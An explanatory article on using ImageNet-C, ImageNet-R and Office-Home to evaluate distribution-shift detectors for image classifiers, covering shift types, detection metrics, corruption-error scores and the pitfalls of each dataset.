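# ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and Office-Home as tests of distribution-shift detectors for image classifiers

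## What is a shift detector supposed to detect?

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and Office-Home are public collections of labelled images. Computer vision researchers built them to study image classifiers on pictures unlike the ones the classifiers learned from. An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs one label from a fixed list. A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of the classifier's training data and that of the data it now receives. Researchers now also use the collections to test shift detectors, which are any procedures that signal a distribution shift, whether from one image, a batch or a stream.

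Classifiers need an alarm because their failures are hard to notice. A classifier outputs a label however strange the image is, and it often assigns high confidence to a wrong one (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*). Operators can't simply count the errors, because in deployment the correct labels usually arrive late or not at all (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026, *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*). They do have the incoming images.

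Distribution shifts can pose different problems for a classifier. Suppose one was trained on ordinary photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, including dog breeds and fruit, and now runs in a photo app. Phones with a faulty lens start sending blurred photographs. Some users upload drawings. Someone photographs an animal whose species is not among the 1,000. Then a dog show opens, and terriers, previously rare, make up a third of the pictures.

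### What changes and what stays fixed

Write x for an image and y for its correct label. The training data follow a joint distribution p(x, y), which splits in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

Here p(x) describes which images appear, p(y) how common each class is, p(y|x) which label is correct for a given image, and p(x|y) what the images of a given class look like. We write q for the same quantities after deployment.

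The blurred photographs and the drawings are examples of covariate shift: q(x) differs from p(x), while q(y|x) equals p(y|x). The images change, but a blurred dog is still a dog. The second condition is a fairly strong assumption. In *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) assume that an image corrupted by blur, for example, determines the label exactly as well as the clean image did. This is reasonable for light blur, but false if the blur is so heavy that no expert could tell a Norwich terrier from a Norfolk terrier, even though the photographer still knows which breed the dog was.

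The dog show is an example of label shift. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) uses the term for a change in p(y) that leaves p(x|y) the same. At the show, there are more terriers, but they look the same as before. In the paper's example, a model learns to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays of a population in which 0.1% of patients have it, and one January it starts to output that diagnosis for 5% of patients. Pneumonia has become more common but looks the same on an X-ray.

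Label shift alters p(y|x). For example, if a photograph fits a Norwich and a Norfolk terrier equally well and the two breeds are equally common, each label has a probability of 50%. If Norwich terriers become nine times as common as Norfolk terriers, the probability that the same photograph shows a Norwich terrier rises to 90%, and a classifier that learned the old proportions will be underconfident in that label.

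The unknown species has no correct answer on the list. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, define this semantic shift as having no overlap between the new labels and the training labels, so that p(y) = 0 for every class that now appears. The boundary with covariate shift is less firm than the formula suggests. Yang and colleagues imagine a classifier whose only classes are "dog" and "vehicle". A cat is a new class, but the classifier may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. In that case a cat is just an unusual animal, which is covariate shift under a broader label.

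In all of these cases p(x) changes. A detector that receives images without labels can only compare the current p(x), or some summary of it, with the past one, so an alarm alone is not enough to identify the kind of shift. That also requires an assumption about what has stayed fixed.

### One image, a window, a stream

What a shift detector can be asked to do depends on how much data it has. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) distinguish three problems in *Failing Loudly*. With a single example, the problem is anomaly detection; with a sample, it is a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same distribution; and with data that arrive over time, it is change-point detection.

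A single-image detector labels one picture as in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give the usual form in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for such detectors. A scoring function S gives the image x a score that is higher the more the image looks OOD, and the detector labels x as OOD if S(x) is at least a threshold λ. Researchers disagree about which images should count as OOD. A blurred photo of a dog, for example, is ID under some definitions and OOD under others.

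A window detector compares the k most recent images with a reference sample from the training distribution and returns one verdict on whether they come from the same distribution. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) study this task on ImageNet in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* and stress that the information lies in the population of k images, not in any one of them. In the dog show example, each terrier photograph is ordinary and only the proportion of terriers is odd, so a single-image detector has nothing to flag. Conversely, one picture of an unknown species among 1,000 normal ones will hardly move a statistic computed over the whole window. Rabanser and colleagues state that their window method cannot decide whether a given image is in or out of distribution.

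On a stream, images arrive one by one. The first t₀ follow the old distribution and the rest follow a new one, but t₀ is unknown. The detector's output is the time τ at which it raises an alarm, if it ever does. A monitor that runs for months needs a guarantee on false alarms for the whole run, which repeating a test designed for a single window does not give. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and there is no shift, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, after 20 independent windows, and above 99% after 100.

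### Detecting a shift is not the same as coping with it

Much of the research on distribution shift has aims other than detection, such as keeping classifiers accurate on shifted images. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) define corruption robustness as the probability that a classifier labels a corrupted image correctly, averaged over a set of corruptions. This measure does not reward a classifier for signalling that an image looks unusual.

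Another aim is to adapt the classifier to the new data. *Deep Hashing Network for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Venkateswara, Eusebio and colleagues, 2017) describes unsupervised domain adaptation, in which the developer uses labelled images from a source domain (such as product photographs) and unlabelled images from a target domain (such as clipart) to train a classifier for the target. Test-time adaptation updates the classifier during deployment, as unlabelled images come in. A detector can be part of such a system. Bar and colleagues combine a monitor that gathers evidence of a shift with an update rule that uses that evidence, so the classifier should stay the same when there is no shift.

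A classifier can keep all its accuracy on blurred photographs even though a shift detector flags every one of them, and it can mislabel every drawing without the detector flagging any. Accuracy under shift therefore cannot be used to judge the detector, nor a detection score to judge the classifier, even when both are computed on the same images.

### Scoring verdicts on single images

The standard baseline for S is a simple score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class. The softmax function raises e to the power of each number and divides each result by their sum, which gives positive values that sum to one. The MSP is the largest of these values, max over k of p(y = k|x), and an input with a low MSP is treated as suspicious. With three classes and outputs of 4, 2 and 1, the MSP is 54.6 / 64.7, or 84%. If the 4 were a 5, the MSP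 would be 94%.

That sensitivity is one reason not to take the MSP literally. Hendrycks and Gimpel, who proposed it as a baseline, fed random noise to a handwritten-digit classifier and got an average MSP of 91%. Real digits mostly scored even higher, though, and detection depends on the order of the scores.

The usual measure of that order is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random OOD image gets a more suspicious score than a random ID image. An AUROC of 50% is chance, and 100% is perfect separation. For the noise and the digits, it was 90%.

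It is easy to compute by hand. Let four clean photographs of known classes, all correctly classified, have MSPs of 0.98, 0.91, 0.84 and 0.55, and let four photographs of unknown species have the following:

| Photograph of an unknown species | MSP | Known-class photographs with a higher MSP |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 2 of 4 |
| B | 0.52 | 4 of 4 |
| C | 0.47 | 4 of 4 |
| D | 0.30 | 4 of 4 |

There are 16 pairs, and in 14 of them the unknown species has the lower, more suspicious MSP. The AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%. (A tie would count as half.)

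The name refers to the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. For example, a detector that flags everything with an MSP below 0.7 catches B, C and D, a true positive rate of 75%, and wrongly flags the photograph with an MSP of 0.55, a false positive rate of 25%. The area under the curve is again 87.5%.

An operator has to pick one threshold, and the AUROC doesn't show how well the detector will work at that threshold. Researchers therefore also report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate (FPR@95). They set the threshold to catch at least 95% of the OOD images, then measure the fraction of normal images that are wrongly flagged. With only four OOD images, the threshold has to catch all four. Catching A requires a threshold just above 0.88, which also flags the normal photographs at 0.84 and 0.55. These are half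 of the normal photographs, so the FPR@95 is 50%, even though the AUROC sounds respectable.

Papers differ on which group counts as "positive". Zhang and colleagues use the OOD images, whereas Bar-Shalom and colleagues use the ID ones. The AUROC is the same either way, but the FPR@95 can differ. With ID as positive, the threshold has to accept all four known-class photographs, and the only other image it accepts is A, so the FPR@95 for the same scores drops from 50% to 25%. Readers comparing FPR@95 across papers should first check which group each paper treats as positive.

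Plain accuracy would be worse than any of these measures. If one picture in 100 is OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. When OOD pictures are rare, most flags can also be wrong even at a threshold that looks decent. The threshold of 0.7 catches 75% of OOD pictures and flags 25% of normal ones. With 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are OOD, the detector catches 75 of those and also flags 2,475 normal pictures, so about 3% of its flags are correct. The AUROC doesn't reflect this problem because it doesn't change with the proportion of OOD pictures. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of flags that are correct.

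### Scoring alarms

A window detector is evaluated on whole windows. Its false-alarm rate is the probability of an alarm when nothing has shifted, and its power is the probability of an alarm when something has. Researchers can estimate both by running the detector on many windows. If it fires on 5 of 100 windows of clean photographs and on 80 of 100 windows of blurred ones, the estimated false-alarm rate is 5% and the estimated power is 80%. Power is informative only alongside the false-alarm rate, since a detector that always fires has a power of 100%. Rabanser and colleagues set their tests to a false-alarm rate of 5% and include data with no shift to check that rate. Researchers can also compute an AUROC by treating each window as one example.

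A larger window generally gives a test more power but takes longer to fill. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) measures only the time the test takes to run, not the time it takes to collect a full window, because collection time depends on how fast images arrive in a given application. For an operator, collection may well take longer than the test. If windows of 1,000 images follow one another without overlap and the lens fails at image 400 of a window, the earliest possible alarm comes 600 images later, from a window in which 40% of the images are still clean.

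On a stream this wait becomes the main measure. The detection delay is the number of inputs between the start of the shift and the alarm, τ − t₀. If blur sets in after image 4,000 and the alarm sounds at image 4,120, the delay is 120. An alarm at image 3,000 is a false alarm and earns no credit for speed. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* builds this into a formal criterion, the worst average delay:

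sup over ν of E[N − ν | N > ν]

In this formula from *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025), ν is the time of the change and N is the time of the alarm. The expectation covers only cases where the alarm comes after the change, and the supremum is taken over change times to give the worst case for the detector. The worst case matters because some detectors react more slowly after a longer quiet period before the change.

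Two definitions of false-alarm control are common for detectors that monitor a stream. Liu and colleagues bound the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, however long the monitor runs. Classical methods bound the average run length, which is the expected time until a false alarm, so one will still occur eventually. Detection delays measured under the two definitions are not comparable.

### Why detector researchers borrowed these datasets

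All three datasets were made for purposes other than testing detectors. Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, to measure robustness. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, made ImageNet-R to measure how well classifiers generalise to drawings, toys and other renditions. Venkateswara and colleagues made Office-Home, a set of everyday objects in four visual domains, for domain adaptation. The datasets are practical for detector research because anyone can download them and the images are labelled, so an experimenter knows that a strange picture shows a known class and can also check the classifier's accuracy. Suitable classifiers already exist or are easy to train, because ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R use ImageNet's classes and Office-Home's 65 categories recur in all four domains. Early work on OOD detection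 also repurposed existing datasets, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), because those used for anomaly detection were often of low quality or proprietary. The experimenter still has to define the detection task by choosing the clean images for comparison, deciding which pictures should trigger an alarm and, on a stream, deciding when the shift begins.

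## What does ImageNet-C measure?

ImageNet-C measures how often a classifier errs on photographs with simulated corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich started with the ImageNet validation set, which contains 50,000 labelled photographs of 1,000 kinds of object and is not used for training. They wrote programs for 15 types of corruption and applied each one to the whole set at five severities, producing 75 altered copies, or 3.75 million images.

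Because all 75 copies reuse the clean set's photographs, they contain the same classes in the same proportions, so there is no label shift or semantic shift. If a classifier labels 76% of the clean photographs correctly and only 46% of the foggy ones, the drop can't be due to harder subjects. This is about as close as a large dataset gets to pure covariate shift, at least while the object remains visible.

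| Group | The 15 standard types | Extra type |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Most corruption types imitate something that happens to cameras or image files. Shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, impulse noise from bit errors, and zoom blur from a camera moving quickly towards its subject. The corruptions are grouped loosely. Brightness counts as weather because daylight varies, but contrast counts as digital even though it also depends on lighting.

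The four extra types let developers tune a method on corrupted images while keeping the 15 standard types for testing. Tuning on the standard types will make developers overestimate how well the classifier handles corruptions it wasn't trained on. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of the paper, ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The later version discourages it and asks researchers to say whether they did it. Some work reverses the split. *BIRD* (2025), which transfers robustness from one network to another, trains the teacher networks on the standard types and tests the students on the extra four.

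### Making noise, fog and compression artefacts

Gaussian noise is the simplest type to make. A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers for red, green and blue, which a program can rescale to run from 0 to 1. The program adds a random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero to each number, then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. A larger standard deviation makes the noise stronger. At a standard deviation of 0.1, a mid-grey value of 0.50 lands between 0.40 and 0.60 about two thirds of the time; at 0.3, it lands between 0.20 and 0.80 equally often.

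Hendrycks and Dietterich use the diamond-square algorithm to generate fog with both large banks and small wisps. The algorithm starts from a square with a number at each corner. It sets the centre to the average of the four corners plus a random offset, then sets the midpoint of each edge to the average of its neighbours plus another offset. These points divide the square into four smaller ones, and the algorithm repeats the procedure on each with smaller offsets until every pixel has a value. The program generates a new pattern for each image and lays it over the photograph as a pale layer.

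JPEG compression involves no randomness, so the same photograph at the same setting always gives the same result. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine. It then rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most roughly for the fine ones, and many strengths become zero. At lower quality settings the rounding is rougher, and the decoded picture has visible block edges and smeared detail.

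### Corruption error and the ResNet-50 row

The score starts from the top-1 error rate, the share of images for which the classifier's highest-ranked label is wrong. Write E(s, c) for the classifier's error rate on corruption type c at severity s, and A(s, c) for that of AlexNet, a network from 2012 that serves as the yardstick. The corruption error (CE) for one type is

CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [A(1, c) + … + A(5, c)]

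and the mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 types. Both usually appear as percentages, and lower is better. AlexNet has an mCE of 100 by definition.

Dividing by AlexNet's error rate compensates for differences in difficulty between corruptions. Averaged over the severities, AlexNet mislabels 56.5% of the images with altered brightness and 92.3% of those with impulse noise. The division also means that the same reduction in error changes CE by different amounts. Removing ten percentage points of error lowers CE by about 18 points on brightness but only 11 on impulse noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich note that any baseline would do, including one that is always wrong, in which case CE is the average error rate.

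The table below shows the published results for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that became standard in this research, along with the implied error rates (CE times AlexNet's error). The last column is the relative CE, defined later.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ResNet-50 CE | Implied ResNet-50 error (%) | ResNet-50 relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 | 71 | 104 |
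| Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 | 73 | 107 |
| Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 | 77 | 107 |
| Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 89 | 74 | 126 |
| Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 | 61 | 107 |
| Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 | 64 | 110 |
| Snow | 86.7 | 78 | 68 | 101 |
| Frost | 82.7 | 75 | 62 | 97 |
| Fog | 81.9 | 66 | 54 | 79 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 57 | 32 | 62 |
| Contrast | 85.3 | 71 | 61 | 89 |
| Elastic | 64.6 | 85 | 55 | 146 |
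| Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 | 55 | 111 |
| JPEG | 60.7 | 77 | 47 | 132 |

The 15 CE values add up to 1,153, an average of 76.9. The reported mCE is 76.7. Rounding explains the difference, since each value can be off by up to half a point.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7% measures its error relative to AlexNet's, and is not itself an error rate. ResNet-50's average error on the corrupted images is about 61%, against about 79% for AlexNet. Because CE is relative, a higher CE doesn't necessarily mean that a corruption causes more errors. ResNet-50 makes about as many mistakes on fog as on elastic distortion (54% and 55%), but its CE is 66 for fog and 85 for elastic distortion, because fog was much harder for AlexNet.

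### Fewer errors, larger losses

Some of a classifier's mistakes on foggy photographs have nothing to do with fog, because it would have mislabelled the clean versions as well. The relative corruption error subtracts the clean error rate at every severity:

Relative CE(c) = Σₛ [E(s, c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [A(s, c) − A(clean)]

Relative mCE is again the average over the 15 types. It can get worse while mCE improves, as the results for pixelation illustrate. AlexNet's error rises from 43.5% on clean photographs to 71.8% on pixelated ones, an increase of 28.3 points. The error of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, rises by 27.2 points, from 30.2% to about 57.4%. ResNet-50's rises by 31.4 points, from 23.9% to about 55.3%. ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes on pixelated photographs than ResNet-18, but its error rises more because its clean error is 6.3 points lower and its error on pixelated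 photographs is only about 2 points lower. Its relative CE for pixelation is 111, against 97 for ResNet-18.

The same thing happens to a lesser degree across all 15 corruption types. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, mCE improves from 84.7 to 76.7, while relative mCE worsens from 103.9 to 105.0. Hendrycks and Dietterich conclude that corruption robustness itself barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet, and that most of the mCE gain came from better overall accuracy.

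Relative mCE also has a weakness. A classifier that labels every image "terrier" is wrong equally often on clean and corrupted images, so it gets a perfect score of zero. mCE and relative mCE therefore need to be read together. Some networks in the original comparison improved both. For example, ResNeXt-50, a variant of ResNet-50 with a clean error of 22.9%, had an mCE of 68.2 and a relative mCE of 88.6.

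### Scores since 2019

The ResNet-50 figures are now out of date. The supplement to *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, 2021) reports an mCE of 65.8 for a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet. The project's documentation, mirrored by the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms, has a leaderboard for ResNet-50 networks trained only on standard ImageNet. The best entry has an mCE of 53.6 and was trained on images altered in varied ways, which may resemble the test corruptions to some extent.

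Large pretrained networks have since reached much lower mCEs. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a 6.7-billion-parameter network trained on images without labels. The paper reports an mCE of 19.6 for the frozen network with a single linear layer trained on ImageNet on top, the lowest among the nine pretrained networks for which it reports an mCE.

| Classifier | Clean error (%) | mCE |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 |
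| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-50, best leaderboard entry | 24.2 | 53.6 |
| SigLIP 2 | 10.9 | 30.0 |
| DINOv2 | 12.7 | 24.1 |
| PEcore | 10.7 | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 11.6 | 19.6 |

The last four rows aren't directly comparable with the first three, because those networks were trained on far larger image collections and take images of 448 or 512 pixels a side, where the leaderboard uses 224. Still, the change is large. DINOv3's mCE of 19.6 corresponds to an error rate of roughly 15% on corrupted images, about four points above its error on clean images, while the gap for ResNet-50 was 37 points.

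Higher clean accuracy doesn't guarantee a lower mean corruption error (mCE) among the newer networks either. SigLIP 2 makes slightly fewer mistakes than DINOv3 on clean photographs, but its mCE is ten points higher.

### Equal weights

Hendrycks and Dietterich's definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by its approximate real-world frequency. The mCE instead gives equal weight to all 15 corruption types, and to all five severities before the division by AlexNet's errors.

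The equal-weight average error rate of 61% can be far from the rate for a particular camera. By the implied error rates above, ResNet-50 would mislabel about 43% of images from a camera whose only problems were fog and changing daylight in equal shares, and about 74% from one whose only problem was a noisy sensor.

Seven of the 15 corruption types are noise or blur. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) consider this too many and note that ImageNet-C lacks occlusion, translation and rotation. To check for overlap, they trained copies of ResNet-18, each on one kind of noise or blur, and divided accuracy on altered images by accuracy on clean ones. The ordinary network scored 0.81 on Gaussian noise and 0.79 on salt-and-pepper noise, which is similar to impulse noise. After training with speckle noise alone,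 it scored 0.97 and 0.96. The four blurs gave similar results. The experiment was small and used only five broad animal classes, but it suggests that seven of the 15 entries in an mCE amount to roughly two separate tests.

The overlap doesn't extend to every pair of corruption types. *AR2* (2025) presents a method that repairs a network for one type at a time. On ImageNet-C, there are 15 × 14 = 210 ways to pair a repaired type with a different one. Robustness to the second type held steady or improved in 138 of these pairs and got worse in the other 72.

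Testing many corruption types, however they are weighted, can reveal harm that a test with noise alone would miss. When Hendrycks and Dietterich put a denoising filter in front of ResNet-50, its mean corruption error (mCE) rose from 76.7 to 82.1. They suspect that the filter removed fine detail from images that had no noise in them.

A study that averages a detector's AUROC over the 15 corruption types also gives extra weight to noise and blur. A detector that is very good at those and mediocre at everything else will get a higher average than it would on a more balanced list of corruptions.

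### Severity is a rank within one type

Severity 3 only means "stronger than severity 2 of the same corruption". AlexNet's error rates already show that severity levels are not comparable across corruption types. *SwordBench* (2026) gives a more recent example with CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions. Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy from severity 3, while shot noise does so only from severity 4. A detector reported to work "from severity 3 up" therefore needs a different size of change for each corruption.

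At the highest severity, the original label may no longer fit the image. *SwordBench* leaves out severity 5 because the corruption often obscures the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich describe the corruptions as ranging "from negligible to pulverizing". An average over all five severities therefore mixes nearly clean photographs with some that a person couldn't label.

Laugros and colleagues instead set the lower limit of each corruption's strength where an ordinary network's accuracy began to fall, and the upper limit where the picture became visually disturbing to humans. These criteria are the same for every type of corruption, but the lower limit depends on which network they used.

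### Storage, type counts and names

Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all of ImageNet-C as lightly compressed JPEG files, so images with other corruptions, such as Gaussian noise or fog, also have slight JPEG compression. This probably has little effect on most classifiers, but sensitivity to compression varies. SqueezeNet, a small network with a slightly lower clean error than AlexNet, has a CE of 134 on the JPEG corruption.

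The storage format is a more serious concern for a detector. If the reference images are the original ImageNet photographs and the test images come from ImageNet-C, the two sets differ in processing as well as corruption. A detector could respond to the extra round of compression and be scored as having detected light blur. Experimenters can rule this out by resaving the clean photographs with the same processing steps.

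Generating the corruptions in memory would avoid the extra compression, but each laboratory would then test on slightly different images. For this reason, the project's documentation recommends the stored files. Scores on the stored files can still depend on the software used. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, found that some published scores came from inconsistent image processing at test time, and they warn that differences in JPEG decoding can also cause errors. They therefore ran all 48 of their networks on one system instead of copying scores from papers.

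They also count 19 corruption types, as *SwordBench* does, including the four extra ones, while *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) uses 15. The difference may be small, since AlexNet's average error is 78.9% over the 15 types and 78.1% over all 19. But a network tuned on the extra four can look better on the longer list. The stated count isn't always reliable. *CORE-STACK+* (2026) reports an mCE on 19 types but names only 18, omitting Gaussian blur, and classifies spatter as a digital corruption.

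The meaning of "mCE" varies between papers too. *Suppress and Diversify* also uses it for the average error across four benchmarks. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (2025) uses it for plain error rates, averaged over severities for each type of corruption. A reader who finds an mCE of 30 should check whether the paper divided by AlexNet's errors.

### CIFAR-10-C

Hendrycks and Dietterich also released CIFAR-10-C, which applies the corruptions to CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures (32 × 32 pixels) in ten classes such as aeroplane, frog and truck. It contains 75 corrupted copies of the 10,000 test pictures, or 750,000 images in total. Networks for such small pictures take little compute to train, so researchers can run many more experiments than on ImageNet.

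CIFAR-10-C remains in use. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* tests its classifier on it and reports error rates from 24% for brightness to 55% for impulse noise. But CIFAR-10-C is a poor substitute for ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich write in the 2018 version of their paper that results on 32 × 32 images did not predict corruption robustness on larger ones. A plausible reason is scale, since a three-pixel smear spans about a tenth of the width of a CIFAR image but little more than 1% of the width of a 224-pixel image. Whether the same is true of detectors has to be tested separately, but success on CIFAR-10-C alone is weak evidence that a detector works on full-size photographs.

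### 50,000 photographs, many times over

ImageNet-C contains 75 corrupted copies of each image in the ImageNet validation set, so its 3.75 million images are not independent tests. A classifier that mistakes a half-hidden terrier for a cushion in light fog will probably do the same in heavier fog. A wrong label in the validation set is repeated in all 75 copies. Gavrikov and Keuper also test on ImageNet-ReaL, a relabelled version of the set that corrects some of the wrong labels.

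A standard formula from survey statistics shows how much the copies are worth. Let ρ be the average correlation between a classifier's errors on two copies of the same photograph. The effective number of independent images is then

N = 3,750,000 / (1 + 74ρ)

With ρ = 0, each copy gives as much information as a new photograph. N drops to about 446,000 with ρ = 0.1, to about 99,000 with ρ = 0.5, and to 50,000 with ρ = 1. Even 50,000 independent images are enough to estimate an overall error rate to within about half a percentage point.

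Many experiments use less data, though. *Later Is Better* (2026) tests a way of speeding up networks on ImageNet-C̄, a later suite with ten other corruptions, using only severity 5 and a standard subset of 5,000 images. Its smallest gain for one of the two networks, on blue noise, is 0.26 percentage points, or 13 photographs. Testing more corruptions on the same 5,000 photographs can show that a gain recurs, but it adds no new photographs.

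A less visible mistake is to set a detector's threshold on some copies of a photograph and test it on others, which in effect reuses the same pictures. All versions of a photograph have to go in the same set, either the one for setting the threshold or the one for testing.

Window tests have a related problem if the reference sample consists of the clean originals of the photographs in the window. The two samples then show identical subjects and differ only in the corruption. In deployment, the two samples always show different subjects, and the detector has to tell a real shift from that ordinary variation, so power and false-alarm rates from matched samples may not hold there. Drawing the reference sample and the window from separate sets of photographs removes the problem. A window of 1,000 images drawn at random from all of ImageNet-C also contains about ten pairs with the same source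 photograph, but that few are harmless.

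## What do ImageNet-R and Office-Home measure?

ImageNet-R and Office-Home measure how well a classifier recognises familiar objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as an embroidered lighthouse or a clip-art kettle. People made these pictures for their own purposes, and researchers collected them from the web, so the shifts are more natural than those in ImageNet-C. They are also harder to interpret, because a picture like the embroidered lighthouse has no clean original for comparison. If a classifier gets it wrong, the cause may be the embroidery, the angle, the background or the label.

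### Collecting 30,000 renditions

ImageNet's original annotators were told to collect only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-R (the R stands for "renditions") from the kinds of images those instructions excluded. It is a test set of 30,000 images covering 200 ImageNet classes.

Most of the images came from Flickr. The team searched for a class name together with a medium or style, such as "cartoon", "graffiti", "embroidery", "origami", "sculpture", "tattoo", "toy" or "video game". After a search for "lighthouse cartoon", for example, crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk picked out the results that showed a lighthouse. Graduate students then checked by hand that each image had a single, correct label.

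The team also took line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, a 2019 dataset. They left out mirrored duplicates, all-black images and the "pirate ship" drawings, which ImageNet-Sketch's makers had collected incorrectly. Pirate ships are still one of ImageNet-R's 200 classes, so its pirate ship images presumably all come from the web searches.

Hendrycks and colleagues limited ImageNet-R to 200 classes for several reasons. Some objects rarely appear in art, and renditions of radiators were harder to find than renditions of strawberries. A few classes, such as triceratops, already had many renditions in ImageNet, so more of them would hardly be a shift. Other classes were so alike that annotators would have struggled to tell them apart, such as drawings of Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Using more distinct classes reduces labeling errors. It also makes a classifier's mistakes more informative, since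 confusing a lighthouse with a lobster is a worse error than confusing two terriers.

The list still contains some pairs of similar classes. Of the 200 classes, 31 are dog breeds, including the toy poodle and the standard poodle, which differ mainly in size. A cartoon of a poodle on a blank page gives little indication of its size.

The word "rendition" also covers quite different changes. In a tattoo of a tiger, ink replaces fur, while a picture of a plush tiger is an ordinary photograph of an unusual object. ImageNet-R has no severity scale to order such changes, and its average error depends on the mix of styles that happened to be available on Flickr.

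### ImageNet-200, the matching photographs

ResNet-50 mislabels 63.9% of the images in ImageNet-R and 23.9% of those in the full ImageNet validation set. The difference of 40 percentage points doesn't isolate the effect of the renditions. That would require the model's error on comparable photographs, and the full validation set includes near-identical classes that Hendrycks and colleagues kept out of ImageNet-R.

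The baseline for ImageNet-R is ImageNet-200, the original ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. ImageNet's validation set has 50 photographs per class, so ImageNet-200 has 10,000 test images. ResNet-50 mislabels 7.9% of them, and its accuracy is 56.0 percentage points lower on ImageNet-R. Using all of ImageNet as the baseline would understate the drop by 16 points.

The list of allowed labels has to match as well. A network trained on ImageNet has 1,000 outputs, and an experimenter can accept its top label overall or its top label among the 200. The choice also affects a detector. Suppose the network gives 60% to "toy poodle" and 30% to a breed outside the 200. The MSP is 60%, but if the experimenter drops the other 800 outputs and rescales the rest, it rises to at least 0.6/0.7, or 86%, and a detector that uses the MSP is much less likely to flag the same picture.

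Mismatched classes are easy to overlook. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, recorded which connections inside a network respond strongly to each class, then measured how much these patterns differ between classes. For ResNet-50, the average difference was 0.227 on ImageNet and 0.078 on ImageNet-R. But the ImageNet average appears to cover all 1,000 classes, so part of the change may come from the choice of classes. ImageNet-R's 200 classes are generally easier to tell apart, so a matched comparison would probably show a larger drop. A class mismatch can also make a window detector look successful when it isn't, because the absence of the other 800 classes may trigger the alarm even if the detector doesn't respond to the drawings.

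### Renditions and corruptions test different things

The table shows error rates from the original ImageNet-R study, together with the same networks' mCE on ImageNet-C. The networks date from 2020 or earlier, so these figures are not a guide to current performance.

| Classifier | ImageNet-200 error (%) | ImageNet-R error (%) | Gap (points) | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 56.0 | 76.7 |
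| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 7.0 | 62.8 | 55.8 | 65.8 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 25.1 | 68.6 | 43.5 | 94.0 |
| ResNet-50, style transfer | 8.9 | 58.5 | 49.6 | 69.3 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 | 45.2 | 53.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 6.2 | 57.5 | 51.3 | 66.7 |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 6.1 | 47.9 | 41.8 | 44.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, pretrained on Instagram | 4.1 | 24.2 | 20.1 | 51.7 |

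A smaller gap isn't always an improvement. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny image changes designed to fool it, cuts the gap from 56.0 to 43.5 points, but only because the error on photographs more than triples. The network also gets more renditions wrong.

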